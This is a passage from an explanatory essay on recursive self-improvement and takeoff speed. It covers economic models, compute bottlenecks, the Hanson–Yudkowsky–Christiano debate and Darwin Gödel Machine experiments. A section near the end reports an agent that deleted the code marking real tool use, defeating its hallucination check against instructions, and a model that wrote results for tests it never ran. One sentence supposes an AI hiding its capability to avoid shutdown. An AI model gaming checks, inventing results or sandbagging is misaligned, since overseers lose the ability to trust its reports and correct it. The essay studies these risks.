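| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If an AI is unreliable, people also have to check its work. If the AI does 90 days' worth of a 100-day project in a moment, people still have ten days of work left. If checking takes them another ten days, the project takes 20 days, and the speed-up drops from tenfold to fivefold.

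AI may also take over more of the human steps as it improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that each 1 percent of technical progress shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is also 1, every doubling of the technology roughly halves the human share and doubles the limit in the last column. An AI that only gets faster moves along a row of the table and soon adds almost nothing to the speed of research. To keep accelerating research, it has to learn new kinds of task, which moves it down the table.

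Nobody knows which tasks will be automated last. One candidate is research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, which is also among the hardest abilities to test. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model in which automating both software and hardware research can cause an explosion even if some tasks are not automated, as long as automation spreads fast enough. They have no data on how much those remaining tasks would slow research.

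Progress could also slow if an AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms a model needs, a case considered in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If two necessary processes cost the same and the AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast. The paper therefore predicts "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts the AI can't improve.

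### Computing power for experiments

Testing an idea about AI usually means training a model, and that takes chips. If a developer's AI researchers multiplied a thousandfold overnight, they would still have to share the same chips. Whether this would hold them back depends on how many experiments they could replace with better thinking.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A common formula for research effort F, with K for computing power and L for researchers, is

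F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The halves give the two inputs equal weight. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The next table shows the factor by which research effort grows when the number of researchers increases and computing power stays fixed.

| σ | 100 times as many researchers | A million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
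| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 |

The row for 0.5 matches the results of the formula for leftover steps when AI does half the work. So whether an explosion through software alone is possible depends largely on σ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the ratio of computing power to staff with the ratio of wages to computing prices, because if companies shift heavily towards whichever input has become relatively cheap, the two are probably substitutes. This gave a σ of 2.58, well into the range for substitutes. Changing one assumption gave −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from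 zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The first version counts calculations. The price of a calculation fell steeply compared with wages, and the companies bought far more computing power per employee, which looks like replacing people with cheap computing. The second version counts experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones. If calculations become ten times cheaper but the largest models come to need a thousand times as many, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times more. By this measure, the cost of experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. If they could easily have used people instead, that share would have shrunk.

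The two results depend on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in a large model. If they can, small experiments are enough, and the first estimate is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but it is unclear how far this works for new ideas.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training at every company in every year, because they had a reported ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training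 runs only 10 percent. The first result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

If full-size experiments are essential, computing power still limits progress even as software improves. Better software lets developers run a given experiment with less computing power, but it also makes the largest model they can train more capable, so a test at the new frontier takes the same share of their chips as before. To get around this limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small trials.

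A shortage of experiments slows an AI more if it relies on trial and error. If one in twenty of its ideas works, it needs twenty trials on average for each success, while a researcher whose ideas work one time in five needs five. With the same chips, the AI makes improvements a quarter as fast as that researcher.

Computing power may limit progress in another way. Researchers have found that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T like this:

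C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until there are more chips. However, researchers may have found so many improvements for large models because they expected to build ever larger ones. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for improvements that work with the chips it has.

Spending more on the AI's own thinking has also brought quickly diminishing returns so far. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, six models started from a highly optimised version and could each spend up to $10,000. METR's very uncertain estimate is that each 1 percent of extra speed took about $2,500 of human work. The AI systems found some improvements cheaply,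 but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

### Factories, power and physical trials

Developers can use better software almost immediately, but new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. If software progress stalls for lack of computing power, the two hardware loops could restart it, though more slowly.

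Money could shorten some of the delay. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run does the work of an office worker and earns $20 or even $200. Profits like that would draw trillions of dollars into chip production and pay for AI workers to speed it up. But local opposition can still stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. They also mention limits on electricity and the possibility that the economy won't grow fast enough to keep paying for larger models.

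A long training run sets a minimum time for each generation, and runs can now take three months or more. If nobody could shorten them, there would be at most four generations a year. An AI whose ability doubled with each one would improve sixteenfold every year, which is very fast, but the growth rate would stay constant. Forethought expects faster-than-exponential progress to end roughly when developers can no longer shorten the time between generations. They may be able to shorten it a good deal before then, because more efficient training takes less time and developers can improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

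A shortage of training data could also slow self-improvement. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make up for this by training on their own work once it has been checked. Biology offers fewer quick checks, because an experiment on living cells can go no faster than the cells' own processes. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues more broadly that getting good at solving problems requires a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, costly contact with the real world.

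This is a stronger objection to superintelligence than to self-improvement. AI research takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, so an AI could get much better at it while remaining mediocre at medicine or diplomacy. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities like these are more likely to accelerate in the near term than abilities across the board, though they allow that this might lead to discoveries that improve other abilities too, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. Without such a discovery, rapid self-improvement could produce an extraordinary AI researcher that still needed years of experience to become good at everything else.

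### Resources already in place

Yudkowsky argued in December 2008 that AI might escape such limits by drawing on resources that already exist. His main example was a slowly improving AI that suddenly takes over or rents ten thousand times as many computers. Each new idea is then worth more to it, because a change that saves 1 percent of its computing frees the equivalent of ten machines out of a thousand, but 100,000 out of ten million. Its multiplication factor k could therefore rise above 1 before the AI became any better at design, just as k rose in Fermi's pile when his team added more of the same uranium.

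He didn't think more hardware would help a program that had nothing to build on. He said he would not fear Cyc, a program full of hand-written common-sense facts, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

Another unused resource was processor speed. Neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than about a hundred sequential steps. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's billions of parallel cells mostly make up for this slowness, and that a well-designed program could think much faster than a human on a midsize group of computers. Since computers had become fast before anyone knew how to make them think, the right theory could make all that speed useful at once. One reader objected that the brain's parallel processing contributes to thinking in its own right. Today's neural networks partly support this objection, because they also need vast numbers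 of parallel calculations. Developers have bought enormous amounts of hardware to run them, so there is probably less unused computing power left for a clever theory to exploit.

That hardware could suddenly provide a large supply of automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day for a human. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research instead of serving customers.

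Such a workforce would end any shortage of researchers but would do little about a shortage of experiments. If σ is 0.5, even a millionfold increase in researchers only doubles research effort. The company could use some of those chips for experiments, but it would then have fewer AI researchers. Yudkowsky also thought people didn't make full use of the experimental data they already had. An AI that could learn more from existing data would need fewer new experiments, though nobody knows how much is left to learn from that data.

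### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI already speeds up research enough for progress to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Then they follow an improvement around the loop and multiply three numbers:

- the returns to research, r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year
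- the gain in ability from better algorithms, which is about 6.5 ECI points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7
- the extra research effort that one more ECI point makes possible

The product plays the same role as k, so the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first two numbers are 1 and 6.5, so the third must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

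The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15 percent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

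Even 9 percent may be too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their gain and engineering is only part of research. If engineering were half of research, the formula for leftover steps would turn a fourfold gain into a 1.6-fold one, or about 3 percent a point. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more. The threshold also depends heavily on r, and 9 percent would be enough if r were 1.7 instead of 1. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call these estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

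In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. One assumption can explain much of the difference. If engineering counts as half of research, the loop would need to be about five times stronger.

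Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Using estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, assuming r stays that high and no other bottleneck appears. But these estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who put all of them below 1 after correcting for fixed computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computing limits could lower r, and that the formulas come from industries growing by a few percent a year and may fail at much faster growth.

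Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but later evidence has weakened that point. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a newer report in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. The report relied on private data and Anthropic's own index of ability, so outsiders can't easily check it. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post linked to a campaign group, that Anthropic has acknowledged it may be advancing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano, long the main defender of a slower takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

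Progress could double in speed even if the loop could not sustain itself. A loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the effect of any outside push, such as a new data centre, and one with a strength of 0.6, roughly what Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, multiplies it by 2.5. The same formula applied to Fermi's pile below its critical point. To tell whether the loop's strength has passed 1, observers would need to know whether progress would keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff, and so far Anthropic has kept adding both.

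## The case for a soft takeoff

Even a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement would not necessarily put one AI far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson and Christiano both accept that AI will speed up AI development, perhaps enormously. But Hanson doubts that the gains would stay inside one project, and Christiano doubts that a very powerful AI would arrive without slightly weaker ones before it.

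### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson began the 2008 debate (Hanson and Yudkowsky) with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which asks a venture capitalist for millions to develop a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, yet he counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

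The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools of this kind. In 1968 his team gave a public demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had such a head start in such an important technology. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

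Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions did not improve the brains of the team that produced them. This fit his theory of history, in which the largest accelerations come from new kinds of designer, such as natural selection and the human brain. Smaller ones, he argued, come from changes in how a designer works, such as sex in biology or writing and science among humans.

Hanson thought the theory fit the record poorly. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were changes of the smaller kind, and none was the arrival of a new designer. Humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, although the theory implies that humans should have raised them by far the most. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

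These objections weaken Yudkowsky's account of the past more than his forecast. Engelbart's failure is only modest evidence about how an AI that can redesign itself would develop.

### Ability as a mass of content

Hanson also takes "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he argued that a much better innovator would need better versions of perhaps thousands of mental modules, which is too much for one project. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard only that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might likewise think a single blacksmith could forge an industry.

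Robin Hanson has made the same case in several interviews. He told the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) that a hard takeoff was very unlikely because the brain seems to consist of many modules with different structures. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that innovation is mostly many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. A big leap in AI without much warning would not fit that pattern.

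*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book in which he gives fifteen reasons against a local intelligence explosion. One is that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in sixty years of research. Another is that humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may not have required a much better brain. A reader objected that the works Hanson cites do not support such confident claims. Muehlhauser agreed, though he considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the intelligence explosion hypothesis.

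Deep learning is the main problem for this view. In *Shared AI Wins*, a post from December 2008, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. He had a higher opinion of Cyc, the program full of hand-written facts. Since then, one general training method applied to huge amounts of text has produced models that write code, translate and answer legal questions, without anyone writing a module for each skill. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the two men's predictions, thinks Hanson's position implied that deep learning could not work at all.

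Hanson was right that AI would need a great deal of content. The text that these models learn from is accumulated content, written by a very large number of people. But he expected a community to assemble AI's content piece by piece, whereas a training run can absorb it in months, and anybody with a copy of the finished model has all of it.

Hanson's forecast has changed little. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a recap in which he expects that sometime in the next few centuries, the world economy will shift over about a decade to the much faster growth he had long predicted. In a 2024 podcast debate, he said it was quite possible that people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. That looks much too slow now, but the argument about sharing doesn't depend on the date.

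In the same debate he argued that small parts of the world rarely grow faster than the whole for long, because they grow by trading with everyone else. His opponent answered that only humans share in this growth. Apes do not, and neither do horses now that people have stopped using them for transport.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that if many people want something, and a slightly worse version is easier to make and nearly as useful, somebody will make the worse version first. So before an AI speeds up AI research radically, an earlier one will speed it up significantly, and one before that will speed it up a little. This argument does not depend on what intelligence consists of. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, suggests that this gradual speedup had already started with Codex, an OpenAI model that helped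 programmers write code.

Even a soft takeoff may be rapid. 80,000 Hours imagines a company that starts with 10 million digital workers and makes three years of progress in one. A year later, it could run about 270 million, each more capable than before. That growth would still count as continuous. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance when Alexander wrote.

Technologies have usually improved without large, sudden jumps, which supports the case for a soft takeoff. Researchers at AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends in which they suspected sudden jumps and found ten large, well-documented ones. Because they chose trends likely to contain jumps, the rate across all technologies is probably lower. Some of the jumps occurred because a technology was useless below a certain level. Aircraft had been improving for years, but the first one able to cross the Atlantic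 without stopping was far faster than any ship, so the record crossing time fell abruptly.

Yudkowsky thinks AI could behave like the aircraft. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The right measure would have shown a steady trend throughout, but nobody knows in advance which measure that is or at what level the trouble starts.

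Economic statistics might not give much warning either. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they work, and an AI that expected people to shut it down could pretend to be less capable than it was.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is the step from chimpanzees to humans, which took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. Alexander calculates that the same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, would be about one year. He says the comparison is very forced, but if AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, the economy would have no time for a four-year doubling first.

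Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so simple changes that would have helped a great deal could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their models useful, and they will not pass up an easy tenfold improvement. Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when people select for general ability, but he did not think it followed that useful, half-general systems would come well before fully general ones. Christiano's argument is stronger because it explains why the example might not apply to AI, while Yudkowsky's reply leaves open whether it does.

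### Mediocre self-improvers

The two also disagreed about how self-improvement would begin. Christiano wrote that before any AI is great at self-improvement, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops do not work so smoothly. He said there is a "very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor k of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

That depends on how many generations go by. The table starts with one unit of improvement and adds up everything that follows from it.

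| Generations | Total when k = 0.999 | Total when k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

Yudkowsky is right about a program that rewrites itself thousands of times a day, but if each generation is a new model that takes months to train, the two cases are almost indistinguishable for the first twenty generations. There would also be warning, because AI would already be speeding up research dramatically before the loop could sustain itself. With k at 0.9, each improvement eventually yields ten.

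The remaining question is how long k would stay in the middle range. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming that mediocre self-improvers would precede great ones by five years rather than five days. Humans took about 10,000 years to get from poor methods of improving their own thinking to building the first AI systems, which is a very short time on evolution's timescale. Yudkowsky suggested that the equivalent period for AI might be a month, or even an hour.

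### What would count against each of them

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued directly in an online chat in September 2021. Alexander found the exchange rather disappointing because they spent most of it trying to work out where they disagreed. They agreed to look for predictions about the next five years that would show whose view was more accurate.

Christiano was willing to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, and its results on any benchmark already in use. He would be wrong if world output doubled in a single year without first doubling over a four-year period. He explained AlphaGo's sudden success by saying that too few people had cared about Go to make the intermediate advances. He expected far fewer such surprises with hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars going into AI, so frequent jumps in a well-funded field would count against his view.

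Yudkowsky's view was harder to test, because he expected steady growth until everybody suddenly died, and until then the world he predicted would look much like Christiano's. But going by his remark about five years and five days, a long period in which AI systems were useful for AI research without taking it over would favour Christiano.

Three months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano found something to bet on. Yudkowsky thought AI was a little more likely than Christiano did to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025, and models reached the gold-medal standard that year. Alexander had said that this result should move people slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. It shouldn't move them further, because the two men's estimates were close and a good score in mathematics is weak evidence about how a takeoff would go.

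### One winner or many

In section 3.9 of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky explains what decides whether a takeoff is local or shared. He starts with the fact that China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent. This is puzzling because, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows most should pull further ahead. China grew faster because it could easily import knowledge that already existed elsewhere.

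The early relatives of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because no useful genes crossed from one line to the other. If they had, chimpanzees would have kept up, as China did. Better brains may have made further improvements to the brain more valuable, but that alone would not have created the gap.

A simple model combines the two cases. Measure the leading project's lead in doublings of ability. Each month rivals close a share s of the lead by copying, hiring away staff and reading published research. Meanwhile the lead helps the project's own research enough to extend it by a share c. After a month the lead is

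lead × (1 + c − s)

If s is 20 percent and c is 5 percent, the lead shrinks by 15 percent a month and halves in a little over four months. If c rises to 30 percent, the lead grows by 10 percent a month and more than triples in a year. For the chimpanzees, s was zero, so any positive c would have widened the human lead.

In 2008, Hanson listed the factors that affect s and c. Leaks of information, shared standards and firms that need one another's products keep the gaps between competitors small. Designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gaps, as do advantages that earlier winners carry into the next round. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added two more, which were how different the competitors' designs are and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work.

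In his extreme local scenario, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their AIs are so different that an improvement to one is useless to the others. At the other extreme, there are many similar AIs, and an inventor earns more by selling an improvement than by keeping it private. By the time anyone has solved 90 percent of an important problem, someone else has already solved at least 88 percent.

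A lead can also become overwhelming without getting any longer in days. If a rival follows the same path a fixed time behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lag / doubling time), which grows as the doubling time shrinks.

| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage with a 7-day lead | With a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.01 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 16 times |
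| 1 week | 2 times | about 170,000 times |
| 1 day | 128 times | more than 10^36 times |

In Yudkowsky's argument, very high returns turn a seven-day lead into a gap large enough for the first AI to shut down its competitors. He gives an extreme example that even he finds implausible, in which a trick yields superintelligence five seconds after somebody discovers it. No rival would happen to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it. Very high returns therefore produce a single winner almost regardless of how many projects there are or how much they normally share.

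He expected returns to be large, so he leaned towards the local scenario. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, and that this had shifted his view significantly. He also thought the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it. For example, a well-funded project with good intentions might build a lead in a world that would otherwise have had many competing AIs.

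A takeoff shared among many AIs could still leave humans out. Discoveries about thinking do not transfer easily to human brains, which in Yudkowsky's phrase have "no USB ports". Unless some AIs particularly wanted to help humans, they would usually get a better return by investing in one another. Humans would be like a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

### How the two views have fared

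So far, AI companies have behaved much as Hanson expected. Their language models mostly use variants of one basic design, researchers move between companies, and developers can train a model on a better model's answers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anybody can download and run, were about four months behind the best models overall. The lead also changes quickly. On the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model shared first place in early September 2026, and two newer Anthropic models had passed both by the end of the month.

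These comparisons leave out whatever developers keep for their own use, so the real gaps may be wider. They also come from a period of fairly slow growth by the standards of the last table. If ability doubles every four months, a four-month lag gives the leader a twofold advantage. If ability doubled every week and copying still took four months, the leader's advantage would be decisive. Small leads today are good evidence about s, but much weaker evidence about what c would be if AI did most of the research.

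The evidence on Christiano's test also favors him. Five years after the debate, AI systems have been useful to AI researchers for years without replacing them, and capability indexes have climbed without an obvious break since 2024. In an analysis reported by Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

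The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reads the same period differently. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics closely enough for the same kind of progress to happen there. A gradualist can point out that many models of intermediate ability came in between, though three years is still a short time to go from arithmetic mistakes to research.

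Yudkowsky replies that the early success of deep learning favored his side of the debate with Hanson even more strongly than his own position did. This is a fair point against Hanson's view of intelligence, but it does little to support the case for a local takeoff, because deep learning needed enormous numbers of chips, and several companies could buy them.

Some people still expect a hard takeoff. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), defends a scenario in which a small group finds a much more powerful kind of AI. He thinks the human cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which today's models lack. He admits that most safety researchers consider such a takeoff extremely unlikely or already disproved. He grants that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier, though he offers wheels on suitcases as an exception.

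Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and firm gradualist who treats AI as a normal technology, said in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that this view holds unless something like recursive self-improvement disrupts the pattern of gradual change. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Flawed builders in a soft takeoff

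A soft takeoff gives people time to step in, even though a flawed AI could still build a better one. If each generation takes months, developers can test a model, repair it or abandon it before it builds anything. Regular repairs can keep an AI's goals from drifting far if people can detect the drift.

Competition between developers makes flaws in a model easier to detect. A company can use another developer's model to examine its own, and a model with a different training history is less likely to have the same blind spots. A capable AI with bad goals would also face other capable AIs, not just unaided humans.

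But sharing spreads faults along with improvements. If every developer copies the same training method and trains on the same models' answers, a hidden flaw in one system may be in all of them, and using one system to check another would then be of little use.

Competition also limits how long a company can stop to repair its AI. If the leader is four months ahead and stops for six months to fix its AI's goals, a rival that carries on will catch up after four months and have the most capable AI for the last two. A project with a lead of several years could pause that long and stay ahead, although nobody could make it pause.

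In a shared takeoff, people can also benefit even if only some developers give their AIs the right goals. Yudkowsky calculates that if one in a million cooperating AIs cared about people, it could secure a millionth of the universe for purposes that humans value, which is a great deal of matter and energy. In a local takeoff, everything depends on the single winner. In both cases, somebody has to work out how to give an AI the right goals before the growth begins.

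Alexander ends with the LessWrong writer Raemon, who finds Christiano's soft takeoff potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's hard one. Surprising inventions would keep changing what people could do, so plans made for today's conditions might stop working. Ordinary, badly understood systems could kill everyone before any superintelligence existed, and people who prevented that would still need a plan for later systems.

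## What today's imperfect AI systems contribute to AI research

Whether takeoff is soft or hard, the argument that a flawed AI could build its way to superintelligence begins with an unreliable system building a better one. Researchers have tried this on a small scale with programs that rewrite their own code, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The models used make frequent mistakes and nobody fully understands them, so this work is a fair test of the argument's first step.

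### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. The idea remained theoretical, because in practice nobody can prove that a typical change to an AI will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

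Their system improves coding agents. A coding agent is a language model plus ordinary program code, which gives the model its instructions and lets it read, edit and run files. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers with few offspring are the likeliest choice, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
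2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent, first on 10 tasks and then on more if it can still edit code.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

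After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Most of the new features were practical details, such as viewing part of a file, replacing a single piece of text instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task before a model chose the best. A system of modest ability found these improvements, and they fit Hanson's picture of progress as a mass of details.

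To test whether the improvements helped the agents improve further, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made every change. Its gains came early and then tapered off. In another version, they kept only the latest working agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, the system could recover from such changes. The best agent on SWE-bench came from a line whose score had twice dropped below the previous generation's, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded it.

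The new features also worked outside the setting in which they evolved. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 percent of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, about twice as much as the first agent. But some of the apparent gain was probably luck. The best Polyglot agent solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7 percent of the full set.

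The agents improved only the code around the language model. The model itself, the tests and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually rewrite the scripts that train the model, but they left this out because training takes so much computing. Without that step, the model limits how far an agent can get, much as Yudkowsky's compiler can apply only so many optimisations. The researchers don't know whether a longer run would have brought further gains, and one run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

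### How an agent beat its own check

A separate experiment had a less encouraging result. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote results for software tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues used their system to look for an agent that would stop doing this. An agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score one point for avoiding this and a second for using tools every time it called the model.

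In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The detector then had no markers to find, but the model could still invent results.

This may have been an innocent mistake, since the agent's comments in the code describe a tidier format for the log. But the selection process ranks agents by score, regardless of intent, so the agent that disabled the check ranks above the one that partly solved the problem and is more likely to be chosen as a parent.

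The earlier hypothetical example of an AI proposing 100 changes assumed that the test lets through a fixed share of the harmful ones. That share can grow if the AI can alter what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see the code. People could still trace the trick because the archive keeps every change as readable code. They could not trace a change to the billions of numbers in a neural network this way.

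Later designs let agents change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of whole family lines instead of single agents. This partly addresses the original's weak assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself. Live-SWE-Agent, another successor, rewrites its tools while working on a task. In Hyperagents, a 2026 system discussed in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), an agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and the gains extend beyond one kind of task. But an agent that can rewrite more of its own code still depends on the ability of the model it runs on.

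### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same cycle to propose, test and keep changes to programs other than itself. Some of these programs help train Google's Gemini models, including the ones AlphaEvolve runs on.

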